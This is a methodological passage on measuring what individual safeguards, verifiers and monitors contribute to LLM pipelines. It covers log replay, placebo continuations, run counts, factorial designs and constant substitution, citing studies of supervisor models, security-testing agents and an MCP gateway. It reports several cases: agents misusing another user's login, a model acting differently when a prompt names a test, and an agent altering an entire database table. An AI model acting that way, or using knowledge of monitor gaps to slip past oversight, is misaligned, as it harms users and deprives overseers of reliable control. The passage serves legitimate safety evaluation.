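In one example, a user was not shown the film *Mary Poppins*, although seven of the nine search routes had nominated it. A fusion step merged the nine lists and kept 200 candidates. A ranking model then put the film 15th, and only the top ten were shown. Switching off SimpleX-I2I, one of the two routes that had not nominated the film, changed nothing on its own. But when three other routes were already off, switching it off too moved the film up to sixth, because SimpleX-I2I had been nominating competing films that took up places among the 200. An investigator who reused the stored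 output of the fusion step would have missed this effect.

A pipeline of safeguards has the same problem wherever capacity is limited. If an employee has time to read only 50 drafts a day, removing the filter sends them more drafts, and they may no longer get to some that they would have corrected. The investigator then has to recompute which drafts the employee reads, as well as what happens to the drafts the filter had blocked.

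Li and colleagues' pipeline is deterministic, so they could check their replay exactly. A second, independent implementation reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes. A replay that involves an LLM verifier can rarely be checked this precisely.

Their results also show why an investigator needs the pipeline's rules as well as its outputs. They compared different rules for combining the nine routes, and the resulting lists disagreed about whether to include an item in only 0.3% to 2.4% of cases. But the sets of routes responsible for leaving an item out differed by 21% to 54%, measured as the share of routes in either set that were not in both. Two pipelines can therefore produce nearly identical results in ordinary use but respond very differently when someone switches off a part.

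### Continuing an agent from the middle of a run

If a pipeline contains an agent that acts over many steps, executing the later steps means resuming the agent partway through a run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. They collected 62 runs in which an agent failed a task and kept failing it on fresh attempts.

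To restore a point in a run, their software repeats the recorded actions from the start and checks that every response matches the recording byte for byte. It then replaces the agent's next action with a different one and has the same agent continue alone from there, five times. In a paired placebo, it puts back the agent's original action and again has the agent continue five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

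The placebo matters because an agent that failed once may succeed on another try. When Canale and Soulis restarted the runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An investigator who reran failed cases without a placebo might credit those successes to the safeguard being tested.

One part of the benchmark directly measures a safeguard, a supervisor model that reviews each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it takes effect and may replace one action per run. The supervisor isn't told whether the run will fail, and 25 of the 87 runs would have succeeded without it. The placebo shows how the same run goes without the supervisor. On the 62 failing runs, the five supervisors tested raised the success rate by 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points. They intervened needlessly in one to eight of the other 25, with almost no effect on the outcome.

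Replay can also show that an intervention did harm, which Jeong and colleagues' formula cannot do. In one case, a model proposed changing a refund amount. None of the five continuations with its correction succeeded, while three of the five with a placebo did.

In another part of the benchmark, 13 models each read the complete record of a failed run, knowing it had failed, and proposed one replacement action. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points in this test but by 30.6 points as a live supervisor on the same runs. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference. Asking a model to find mistakes in runs it knows have failed may therefore overstate what it would catch as a working safeguard.

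Canale and Soulis's study comes close to combining retrospective ablation with cross-model review, in which a model other than the one that produced an output reviews it. Different models review the same records, and replay shows whose corrections help. But the study adds a reviewer to each run rather than removing a safeguard from an existing pipeline. The reviewer also isn't always a different model, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash served as a supervisor and had produced about two thirds of the failing runs.

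The size of these effects probably won't carry over to other systems. The simulated office always responds to the same action in the same way, which a real one wouldn't. Canale and Soulis also kept only runs that rarely recovered when restarted at the first irreversible action. In an ordinary mix of failures, more runs would recover without help, so a supervisor would add less.

### Checking the restored state

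A restored state can look correct and still be wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this with 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script replaced the agent, so no model added randomness. Each restored state had the same hash, a short code computed from the data, as the saved one.

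The restored run diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, however. The saved states did not include the random-number generator's position, so all five copies drew the same wrong sequence of tool failures. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored that position, all 24 restored runs matched the originals.

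The error would not have shown up in a comparison of restored copies with each other or of final scores, which were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such divergence changes the behavior of a model-driven agent. Their experiment therefore shows that the error is easy to make and overlook, but not how much it distorts a typical result.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. The researcher should restore a state from the run, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. The report should include a replay certificate, a measurement of how well restored runs agree with the original when nobody changes anything. Several existing methods continue agents from restored points, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported such a measurement. The byte-for-byte check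 and the placebo in *ReplayRCA* cover much of what the certificate would measure, at least in an environment without randomness.

An exact match may be impossible with a model that runs on its developer's servers. For such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest repeating the continuation and checking that the results agree with the original within a margin set in advance.

The investigator can run the same check on the email pipeline before removing the filter, by rerunning the verifier on the 40 bad drafts it originally received. If the verifier now catches 17 instead of 20, a difference of three drafts can arise with no change to any safeguard, so an estimated effect of that size would be weak evidence that the filter helps.

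### What a log must hold

To replay a pipeline without one safeguard, an investigator needs a log with at least the following:

- the exact version of each model, its settings, and any random seeds;
- the full prompt and other inputs for each step, including retrieved documents and stored memory;
- the state of the databases and tools that the pipeline used, or a way to rebuild it;
- the rules in force, including thresholds, permissions and where each verdict sends an item;
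- the text of blocked items, with each safeguard's score and verdict and the adjudicator's judgment of whether the item was really bad.

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026), a single-author preprint, lists six preconditions for replay that include most of the first four items. Solozobov also requires a record of what any monitor was shown, because a monitor that saw only an agent's actions may judge differently from one that also saw its reasoning. Logging scores is more useful than logging verdicts alone. If the filter blocks drafts that score above 0.8 and the log contains every score, the investigator can work out which drafts it would have blocked at 0.9.

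The last item on the list matters most for safeguards early in a pipeline, because a company can't run the verifier on blocked drafts it has deleted. It may have good reason to delete them, such as when they contain another customer's data. In that case, it could run the verifier on each draft when it is blocked, record the verdict without acting on it, and then delete the text. In the worked example, that would replace the range of 20 to 80 with a single number.

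Published evidence suggests that few outsiders could carry out such a replay. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) examined 55 papers about multi-stage LLM systems from 2022 to 2025. They found no information about randomness, such as seeds or the number of runs, in 75% of the papers and no record of intermediate steps in 61%. They also tried to reconstruct the evaluation setups of 20 papers from the text and appendices alone, and report succeeding with two. That count may be too high, because they required a full specification of the model and their own breakdown shows that none of the 20 papers gave one. The audit covers only what researchers published, and their private logs may contain more.

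Solozobov checked six records of agent runs, three of them synthetic, and found that none met the preconditions for replay. This result was partly predetermined, because the software never gives a full score to one of the fields it requires. The software also tests only some of the six preconditions, and Solozobov did not attempt any replay. More informatively, none of the three real records identified the exact model version.

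### People who adapt to a safeguard

Replay keeps the inputs fixed, which is reasonable when the bad outputs are a model's ordinary mistakes. But people who want something from a pipeline may change what they send once they learn what it blocks.

Suppose fraudsters send the email pipeline 200 requests a month for other customers' data, and a new filter stops 90% of the replies that would have disclosed it. Most of the fraudsters give up. A few months later, the log shows 10 such requests a month, and the filter stopped the replies to 9 of them. If no other safeguard would have caught those replies, replaying the log without the filter gives 9 more leaks a month. But if the company removed the filter and the fraudsters noticed, the number of requests could return to 200. The replay misses this because the log leaves out the attacks that the filter deterred, and deterring them may be most of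 the filter's value.

By contrast, testing a proposed filter on old emails can overstate its benefit. The filter may stop many of last month's attacks, but attackers can reword their requests once it is installed. Meta's figures for PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck have this limitation because they came from recorded attacks, which attackers could not revise after a failure.

People inside the pipeline may adapt too. An employee who knows that a filter has already checked the drafts may read them less carefully than they would without the filter. Similarly, the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more after being told that errors were common. The range of 20 to 80 in the filter-and-verifier example depends on the verifier still catching the same 20 of the original 40 drafts, and even that may not hold if the verifier is a person.

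Switching the filter off for a random 1% of emails wouldn't show how fraudsters would respond to its removal, because they would still expect it to be on. To learn that, the investigator has to let people or models attack the pipeline afresh, once with the safeguard and once without it, with time to learn and adjust in each case.

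## Running the system again with a safeguard removed

An investigator can learn how a system reacts to losing a safeguard by switching the safeguard off and running the whole system again. Replaying a log can't show this. In the email pipeline, the company would turn off the filter, feed in a batch of emails, and let the generator, the verifier and the employee respond to whatever reached them. It would also run the complete pipeline on a similar batch as a control. Each version of the system is one arm of the experiment.

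The experiment supplies the verdicts missing from the log. It also shows reactions to the removal that no log contains, such as an employee reading more carefully once the filter is gone. But runs differ by chance even when nothing has changed, and a model may be able to tell which arm of the experiment it is in.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between identical runs. They gave coding agents 500 software-repair tasks and ran each of 12 configurations ten times. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Results still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero. Rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and one changed word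 can lead an agent to take different steps. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

This variation determines how many runs a comparison needs. Suppose scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and removing the safeguard truly changes the score by $\delta$. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

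$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the coding agents, that means 9 runs per arm to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives similar figures for coding agents working repeatedly on one task. Detecting a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113.

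The email pipeline has the same problem. Suppose that removing the filter raises the expected number of bad replies from 20 to 35 per 1,000 drafts. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the difference between two fresh batches of 1,000 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20+35} \approx 7.4$, so a single batch in each arm could show a difference close to 0 or 30. Replaying one batch avoids most of this noise because the drafts stay the same. Fresh runs are therefore worthwhile mainly when removing the safeguard is likely to change how the rest of the system behaves.

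### When a model can tell which arm it is in

Switching a safeguard off may involve changing a prompt, and the model may then respond to the new wording as well as to the missing safeguard. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a large effect of wording in one model. Bose adapted the Asch conformity experiment, in which several people agree on an obviously wrong answer before the participant speaks. Scripted agents played the group and an LLM played the participant. The model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task, but followed it 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. Two Llama models almost never followed the group under either prompt.

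Bose cautions that the model may have treated the experiment's name as an instruction, rather than recognizing a test and playing along. The cause hardly matters for an ablation, because a few words in the prompt produced a larger change than most safeguards do.

The distortion could go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. An investigator can't assume that a particular model will fit any one of these patterns, so it is safer to keep any mention of an experiment out of the prompt.

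### A security-testing agent and its safeguards

Both problems arise in Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, a single-author preprint by the builder of the system it tests. The system looks for security weaknesses in practice applications that their makers deliberately left vulnerable. An LLM, the orchestrator, plans the tests and proposes findings, each of which claims that a weakness exists and rates its severity. Several safeguards then act on the orchestrator's work:

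- A single piece of code writes every finding and its evidence to the record.
- An evidence rule requires each claim to cite something the system captured, such as a quotation. A matching quotation proves that the citation is genuine, but not that the conclusion is right.
- A governor, made of fixed rules, can lower a finding's severity or mark it false, but it can't raise a severity.
- A verifier, which is a second model, compares each proposed finding with its evidence. Code then applies the verdict. Only this stage can restore a severity that the governor lowered, and it needs an exact quotation to do so.
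- Two separate scope checks limit which machines the agent may contact.

Moutesidis examined what the verifier stage adds to the final report. The outcomes were the number of findings the system suppressed before the report, the precision of the remaining findings, and recall, which here means the share of a fixed list of known weaknesses that a run found.

### The pilot and the review that overturned it

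In a pilot, Moutesidis ran five versions of the system three times each. One had every safeguard, and each of the others lacked one component: the verifier stage, a memory of earlier runs, the scope declaration for the run, or a critic that checked the orchestrator's reasoning. Every run of the full system scored higher on precision than every run without the verifier, and the first write-up called this comparison "clean". Moutesidis then told an LLM to try to disprove the result, and its review found four faults.

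The first fault was in the scoring. Eight keyword rules decided which findings were true, and Moutesidis had tuned them to the titles of the findings in those same 15 runs, so they couldn't provide an independent test of those runs. Any finding that matched no rule counted as false. In 7 of the 15 runs, a finding counted as false although the governor had treated a finding with the same title as real.

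The second fault was in how the pilot packaged findings for a model adjudicator. Each packet contained only a short summary of the evidence, but some findings had their proof in a separate field for raw evidence, so the adjudicator scored them as false. The stage that produced a finding determined where its proof was stored, so the error did not affect all arms equally, even though the adjudicator did not know which arm a finding came from. With these packets, the full system looked like the worst of the five arms. Once the packets included all the evidence, it looked like the best, while the verdicts on the arm without the verifier did not change. Nobody noticed the fault until someone compared the scores with the governor's log.

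The third fault was in the prompt for the arm without the critic, which told the orchestrator that it was reproducing "a controlled arm" of an experiment. Given a result like Bose's, any surprising behavior in that arm cannot be interpreted, and Moutesidis discarded the arm.

The fourth fault was that the clean separation between the full system and the arm without the verifier is what chance alone would produce. Take three runs from each of two arms and rank all six by score. If the arms don't really differ, every way of choosing which three ranks belong to the first arm is equally likely, and there are

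$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

ways to choose. In one of them, the first arm has the three highest scores, and in another it has the three lowest. Complete separation in either direction therefore has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. Five arms form ten pairs, so on average one pair will separate completely by chance. (The pairs share arms, but that doesn't affect the average.) The pilot had exactly one such pair.

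The true chance of separation was probably higher than 10%, because the pilot carried information over from one run to the next within each arm. This could make those runs similar even if the missing safeguard had no effect. Even without carryover, three runs per arm cannot give strong evidence on a test of this kind, because the most extreme ranking has a one-sided p-value of 1/20. With ten runs per arm, complete separation in either direction has a probability of 2 in 184,756.

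A model performed the review, but this matters little because a reader can check this arithmetic and the other faults don't depend on the reviewer's judgment. The pilot also exposed a fifth problem. The setting meant to turn off the system's memory stopped it from writing new memories, but two other routes still supplied the history of earlier runs, so the arm "without memory" had full access to it. Before comparing arms, an investigator has to confirm from the logs that the component was actually off.

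### Twenty runs with and without the verifier stage

For the next study, Moutesidis removed only the verifier stage and ran the system ten times with it and ten times without it. Every run started with a new copy of the same practice application and no memory of earlier runs. Moutesidis mixed the two kinds of run in a random order set in advance, and listed the outcomes to measure and the statistical tests in a dated document before the first run. Claude Sonnet 5 was the orchestrator in every run, and a fresh session of a model from the same family judged the findings without being told which kind of run they came from.

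| Measure | Full system | Without the verifier stage | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed findings, median per run | 2 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Findings in the report, median per run | 16.5 | 17.5 | 0.054 |
| Precision, median | 0.471 | 0.353 | 0.0087 |
| Recall, median | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.158 |
| Findings with too low a severity, all runs | 17 | 15 | 0.854 |

The first row has by far the smallest p-value but is the least informative. The verifier stage's job is to suppress findings, so the number of suppressed findings almost has to fall when the stage is off. Only an automatic rule elsewhere in the system could still suppress findings, and it did so twice in ten runs. The result confirms that the switch worked, which was worth checking after the trouble with the memory setting. It also shows how active the stage was: the ten full runs had 38 suppressed findings, with between 1 and 10 in each.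 It doesn't show whether the verifier suppressed the right findings, because one that rejected findings at random would have passed the same test.

The precision result is better evidence that the stage helps, because rejecting findings at random would not raise precision on average. In a random pair of runs, one from each arm, the full system has the higher precision about 81% of the time. The arms still overlap, since the worst full-system run had a precision of 0.294 and the best run without the verifier had 0.476.

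The median recall figures differ by one item on a list of 20, and the test found no significant difference. This does not establish that recall is equivalent with and without the verifier stage, because Moutesidis had not specified how large a loss would be acceptable. The list also counts one weakness twice. Without the duplicate, the medians are 4 and 3 out of 19.

A count of suppressed findings would miss some of what happened in the runs. Without the verifier, the orchestrator twice identified a finding as false but could not withdraw it. In another run without the verifier, an automatic rule wrongly discarded a real finding, and nothing could restore it. In the full system, the verifier twice made the orchestrator supply an exact quotation before restoring a severity. The verifier therefore corrects errors in both directions, although its name and the main outcome suggest that it only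 filters findings.

### Departures from the plan

Moutesidis lists six departures from the plan. The most serious came after run 11. In one run of each arm, the agent had mistakenly changed every record in a database table of the practice application instead of just one. Moutesidis added a sentence to both prompts forbidding such changes. The study therefore has two periods with different prompts, but both arms changed prompts at the same time. The full system suppressed a median of 2 findings per run before the change and 5 after it, while the system without the verifier suppressed a median of 0 in both periods.

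The other departures are unlikely to have favored one arm:

- The code that hides login details missed one format. Moutesidis left it alone until the study ended, because the plan fixed the version of the system.
- A software revision had added an extra round of tests late in each run, in both arms.
- One run without the verifier briefly retrieved more data than it needed, then repeated the step with a limit.
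- One run wrote to the record of an earlier run because of a leftover file. The system corrected this at once.
- One run seemed to have contacted an outside cloud service. A later review of the code found that it had not.

The orchestrator's prompt revealed which arm it was in, which is a remaining weakness. The system turns off the verifier stage through a sentence in the orchestrator's instructions, and the two prompts differed only in that sentence. Moutesidis found no sign that the orchestrator exploited this information but could not rule it out. An orchestrator whose instructions say that its findings won't be verified might write them up more or less carefully. Any such change is part of the effect for a company deciding whether to use the same switch, but a source of error for a researcher who wants to know what the verifier's judgments contribute. Removing that error would require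 runs in which the sentence and the actual setting disagree.

A decoy machine recorded no contact from the agent in any of these 20 runs or in the 40 runs of the next study. This is little evidence of what the scope checks add, because they were on in both studies. The pilot included three runs without one of the two checks, and the agent did not contact the decoy in those either. The other check may have prevented it, or the agent may never have tried.

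### Separating the verifier from the rules

The 20-run study removed the verifier together with the code that handles its verdicts, so it couldn't show which of them improved the reports. To separate their effects, Moutesidis ran a factorial experiment that tested every combination of the verifier being on or off and the fixed rules being on or off. The fixed rules were the governor and the policy for accepting or refusing verdicts. They were switched only in the software, so the orchestrator's instructions didn't indicate whether they were on. Each of the four combinations ran five times on each of two practice applications, for a total of 40 runs.

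A factorial design uses every run to estimate the average effect of each safeguard. Half of the 40 runs have the verifier and half don't, so comparing the two halves estimates the verifier's effect. The same 40 runs can be divided again to estimate the effect of the rules. However, only 20 runs were informative about precision, because nearly every finding on the second application was true in every arm.

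| | Neither | Rules only | Verifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median precision, first application | 0.400 | 0.312 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| True findings kept | 96.2% | 100% | 98.9% | 93.8% |
| False findings caught | 1.7% | 0% | 17.5% | 22.6% |
| Findings suppressed by the verifier | 0 | 0 | 11 | 18 |
| Findings suppressed by the governor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Findings suppressed by other automatic checks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

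The verifier suppressed 29 findings and the governor none. Earlier drafts of the paper had credited both the verifier and the governor's fixed rules with the cleaner reports. After this experiment, Moutesidis credited the verifier with the suppression and the gain in precision, and described the rules as useful for limiting severity, controlling duplicates and keeping an auditable record. For a builder who can use only one of the two, Moutesidis favors the verifier.

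The evidence for that advice is narrower than it may appear. In the verifier-only arm, code still applied the verifier's verdicts, though under a simpler policy. The experiment therefore shows that these particular rules did not filter out false findings, but not that a verifier would be as useful if the orchestrator were free to ignore it. Also, the governor's main task is to limit severity, so the number of findings it suppresses probably understates its usefulness.

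*MAS-Guard* (2026) reports a similar split among safeguards for groups of cooperating LLM agents, also measured by the system's own builders. Fixed checks on message routing, format and permissions reduced the attack success rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. A guard on each agent reduced it to 7.8% by itself, and to 5.1% when checks on the meaning of messages were added. Here too, the fixed checks may prevent problems that the attack success rate doesn't measure.

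Moutesidis suggests that the rules may add a little to the verifier, because the share of false findings caught was about 5 points higher with both than with the verifier alone. But the share of true findings kept was about 5 points lower. The reported rates and totals imply that the full system caught 14 of 62 false findings and lost 5 of 81 true ones, while the verifier alone caught 10 of 57 and lost one. Differences of four findings could easily be chance, and since the governor suppressed nothing, there is no clear reason to attribute either difference to the rules.

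### The interaction that five runs could not detect

The experiment also tested for an interaction between the verifier and the rules. The reported estimate for precision was +0.04 (p = 0.72), which is weak evidence that no interaction exists. On the first application, the verifier raised median precision by 0.044 without the rules and by 0.188 with them, a difference that would matter to a builder if it were real.

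An interaction is harder to detect than an average effect because it is a difference between two differences. With $m$ runs per combination and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the verifier's average effect has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, and the interaction has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Estimating the interaction with the same standard error therefore takes four times as many runs. The overlap between the arms in the 20-run study suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.1. With five runs per combination, the interaction would then have to be about 0.25 to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is twice the difference in precision that the earlier study found.

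### What the verifier costs

A verifier can also reject true findings. Before the factorial experiment, Moutesidis set a requirement that the full system keep at least 90% of true findings, with 95% confidence. The system kept 76 of 81 (93.8%), but the lower confidence bound was 87.5%, so it did not meet the requirement.

With 81 true findings, the system could have lost at most three and still passed. Moutesidis traces one of the five losses to a fixable fault in the code that hides login details, which had removed text the verifier needed to quote. Fixing that fault would still have left four losses, one too many. The calculation treats the 81 findings as independent, but they come from ten runs that tend to find the same weaknesses, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the bound suggests.

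The adjudicator rated 5 of the 19 findings the full system suppressed as true. Losing those 5 might be acceptable to a team overwhelmed by false alarms, but a team that reads every finding might prefer to receive them all with the verifier's objections attached.

This time, Moutesidis had also set a margin for recall of one item in either direction. On each application, all four arms had the same median recall, which was 3 of 19 items on the first. That is some reassurance about the gap in the earlier study. The full system's median had been 4 of 19 there, so repeating the same configuration changed the median by one item, as much as removing the verifier had seemed to.

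All the figures for precision and true findings kept depend on a model adjudicator, which was Claude Opus in the factorial experiment. Moutesidis registered a blind human review of the same findings as the independent check, but no results appear to have been published by early October 2026. The count of 29 suppressions to none comes from the system's logs and doesn't depend on that review, but judging whether the verifier suppressed the right findings does.

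### Four safeguards in all sixteen combinations

With four safeguards, a full factorial design is still manageable if the runs are cheap. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) tested all sixteen combinations of four written instructions to an agent that uses people's apps on their behalf. They measured how often the agent misused a working login in its notes that belonged to a different user. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash misused the login in 69.2% of runs with none of the instructions and in no runs with all four.

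The contributions of the four instructions follow from the published results by arithmetic, here averaged over two sets of 30 tasks:

| Reduction in misuse, in points | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label each login with its owner | 69.2 | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Use a login only if it matches the requester's own | 68.3 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| Never use another person's login | 52.5 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
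| Check the account after logging in | 27.5 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Sum | 217.5 | 0.8 | 69.2 |

The instructions overlap so heavily that removing them one at a time would have shown almost no effect from any of them. This problem affects more than interpretation, as So and colleagues show. They let an automatic process delete instructions whenever the agent then solved more tasks in a small test. Five of six such processes ended with an agent that was no longer protected, and four of those had deleted every instruction.

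The last instruction scored low partly because of how So and colleagues measured misuse. The instruction is for the agent to look at the account after logging in, and they counted this as misuse if the account belonged to someone else. If looking isn't counted as misuse, the instruction protects about as well as the first two.

The table also applies to only one model. So and colleagues ran the agents that remained after the deletions on a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. It misused the login in 2 of 200 runs when the owner labels and at least one other instruction remained, in 9 of 40 when only the labels remained, and in 89 of 200 when the labels were gone. Instructions that could replace one another for DeepSeek could not for Qwen. A team that changes its model would have to run the factorial experiment again.

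A safeguard can also have no measurable effect because the model already does what the safeguard requires. In a simulated shop, So and colleagues deleted the agent's instruction to ask for confirmation before changing a customer's records. The agent still asked before all 136 changes.

### Designs that leave out combinations

Many studies test fewer combinations of safeguards than a full factorial design requires. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, another single-author preprint, Maiorano (2026) attacked four simulated LLM services with an automated testing tool. The tool found 40 weaknesses in the service with no defenses, 25 in one that refused requests containing known attack phrases, 6 in one that limited the size and rate of requests, and none in one that had both of these defenses and two others. All ten repetitions gave the same counts because the services were simple programs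 that didn't use a model.

The four configurations don't form a two-by-two factorial design, because the fully defended service had two defenses that neither partly defended service had, and no service had the phrase filter and the limits without other defenses. Maiorano acknowledges that separating interactions from independent effects would require a full factorial design.

Even so, the two defenses overlapped. The phrase filter alone removed 15 findings and the limits alone removed 34, a total of 49, when there were only 40 to remove. The overlap is a side effect of the test. The tool sent its requests in quick succession, and once it exceeded the rate limit, the service rejected everything, including tests for weaknesses the limit was not meant to address.

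*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes switching off one safety layer at a time and testing each only on the scenarios it targets, to produce a "marginal contribution matrix", but leaves the full study to future work. This design would miss the kind of effect Maiorano found. If Maiorano had tested the rate limit only against excessive use, the results would not have shown that it was also hiding unrelated weaknesses. In a separate test, Maiorano sent 60 attack prompts slowly enough to stay below the limit, and the service blocked none of them when it had only the size and rate limits.

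## Replacing a safeguard's verdicts with a fixed answer

Anyone who switches off a safeguard also decides, perhaps without noticing, what happens to the inputs it would have judged. This matters most for a routed stage, which receives only the inputs that earlier stages forward to it. Suppose the company changes its email pipeline so that the verifier checks only the drafts the filter marks as doubtful. In one month the filter forwards 100 drafts, 90 of them bad. The verifier rejects 80 of the bad drafts and 5 of the 10 good ones, so 10 bad replies go out.

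With the verifier off, the pipeline could send all 100 doubtful drafts, and customers would receive 90 bad replies. It could hold all 100, and customers would receive none of them, good or bad. Or it could pass the drafts to the employee, who would catch some of the bad ones. The same verifier could therefore appear to prevent 80 bad replies when compared with sending every draft, or to let 10 through when compared with holding every draft.

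Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out that researchers usually evaluate layered defenses by switching off one component, rerunning the benchmark and attributing the drop in performance to that component. One paper they cite says its ablation "isolates each layer's contribution". They object that a routed stage comes with a rule that selects its inputs and another that handles the cases it leaves unresolved. Switching off the stage can also remove both rules, and the drop in performance then measures the combined effect of all three. They include their own earlier work in this criticism.

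### Four ways to change a stage

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş distinguish four operations that people might all call an ablation:

| Operation | What the investigator does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Switches the stage off, so its inputs go wherever the system then sends them | What would change if we took the stage out? |
| Constant substitution | Keeps the stage but replaces every verdict with the same fixed answer | How much do the stage's verdicts matter? |
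| Repair | Corrects a fault in the stage and changes nothing else | Does the system improve when the stage works properly? |
| Transplant | Puts a different, separately tested component in the stage | Would the system benefit from a better component? |

Deletion is the usual way to measure a leave-one-out effect. It is the right operation for a team considering removing a stage, as long as the test sends the stage's inputs where the live system would send them without that stage. A team considering buying a better classifier needs a transplant. Constant substitution takes two runs for a stage with two possible verdicts, one run for each. Repair is possible only when someone has found a fault.

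Researchers who study the inside of neural networks faced a similar problem earlier. They often measure a component's importance by replacing its output with zero and seeing how much worse the network performs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that this removes the information the component carried, but may also disrupt later parts of the network, which process the zero as if it were information. To reduce this second kind of damage, they search for the constant that hurts performance least. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, so most of the importance measured with zero came from the choice of replacement.

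The same reasoning suggests comparing a safeguard with the best fixed answer. If blocking everything the safeguard receives would give the same result, the safeguard's judgment adds nothing, even if letting everything through would make the result much worse.

Repair also has a precedent in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), which describes a method for systems built from several machine-learning components. People correct a component's output by hand to simulate a better component, which can reveal cases where the whole system gets worse after a fix.

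### The gateway and two meanings of "off"

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş applied all four operations to BARBICAN, a gateway developed in their own research group. It screens requests made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for LLM applications to call outside tools such as databases. The gateway decides most requests using text patterns and a language-based risk score. It sends many of the rest to an "arbitration stage", a small neural classifier that labels each one "malicious" or "benign".

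A "malicious" verdict always ends in a block, but a "benign" verdict releases a request only if several further conditions hold. Otherwise, the request stays under review, and because no human reviewer is available, the gateway blocks it unless the remaining evidence against it is weak.

The benchmark has 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, and 7,453 reached the arbitration stage. For the main experiments, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran every prompt through the live gateway again instead of replaying stored outcomes. They wanted to measure how changing earlier stages affected the policy stage, which decides what to do with each request, and its recorded decisions would not have changed in a replay.

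A run with nothing changed reproduced the recorded decision on every prompt. Two more repetitions did the same, so run-to-run variation was not a problem. Changing the arbitration stage gave these results:

| Change to the arbitration stage | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Off, with its inputs allowed | 674 |
| Every verdict replaced by "malicious" | 12 |
| Every verdict replaced by "benign" | 140 |

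The gateway's switch for turning the stage off allows the stage's inputs, so an ordinary ablation table would show 674 changed decisions. Of these, 673 were attacks that the gateway no longer caught, and recall fell from 80.67% to 75.29%. When the stage stayed in place and returned "benign" for every input, the gateway missed only 140 more attacks than it did with the original verdicts, so a reader of the table would wrongly credit the classifier with catching 673. If the switch blocked the inputs instead, only 12 decisions would change, as in the run with every verdict replaced by "malicious".

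The difference comes from the rules that apply to the inputs. When every verdict was "benign", the 7,453 inputs stayed under review unless they met the conditions for release. The gateway blocked 7,301 of them and released 152. With the stage off, the same inputs were no longer under review and faced a looser release rule meant for requests that the gateway had already allowed. A later enforcement step blocked 6,767 of them, and the other 686 went through. (The normal gateway already released 12 of these inputs, which is why the numbers of changed decisions are 140 and 674.)

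The size of the gap also depends on whether "allow limited" counts as an allow. The gateway gives this label to some requests when the remaining evidence against them is weak. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş count it as an allow because they found no restriction attached to it in the code and the request runs as usual. If an operator changed the gateway to block such requests, deletion with the inputs allowed would change no decisions, and replacing every verdict with "benign" would change 12. The classifier's verdicts have little effect under either count, but the claim that deletion overstates their effect almost fivefold holds only for the gateway as it now works.

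### The most that any verdict can change

The two constant runs also limit what any other classifier could do in the same position. Let $B$ be the set of inputs that reach the stage. Since a "malicious" verdict always leads to a block, the verdict can affect the outcome only for inputs that a "benign" verdict would release:

$$R = \{x \in B : \text{the gateway releases } x \text{ if the verdict is "benign"}\}$$

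The gateway blocks every other input in $B$ whatever the classifier decides. Two classifiers can therefore produce different outcomes on at most $|R|$ inputs, where $|R|$ is the number of inputs in $R$.

The original classifier's verdicts led the gateway to release 12 inputs, all of them attacks. In the constant runs, changing every verdict to "malicious" blocked those 12, and changing every verdict to "benign" released another 140. So $|R| = 12 + 140 = 152$, or 0.61% of the 25,000 decisions. Deleting the classifier and allowing the inputs changed 674 decisions. At least 534 of those changes did not depend on the classifier's verdicts, because no verdict could have released those inputs.

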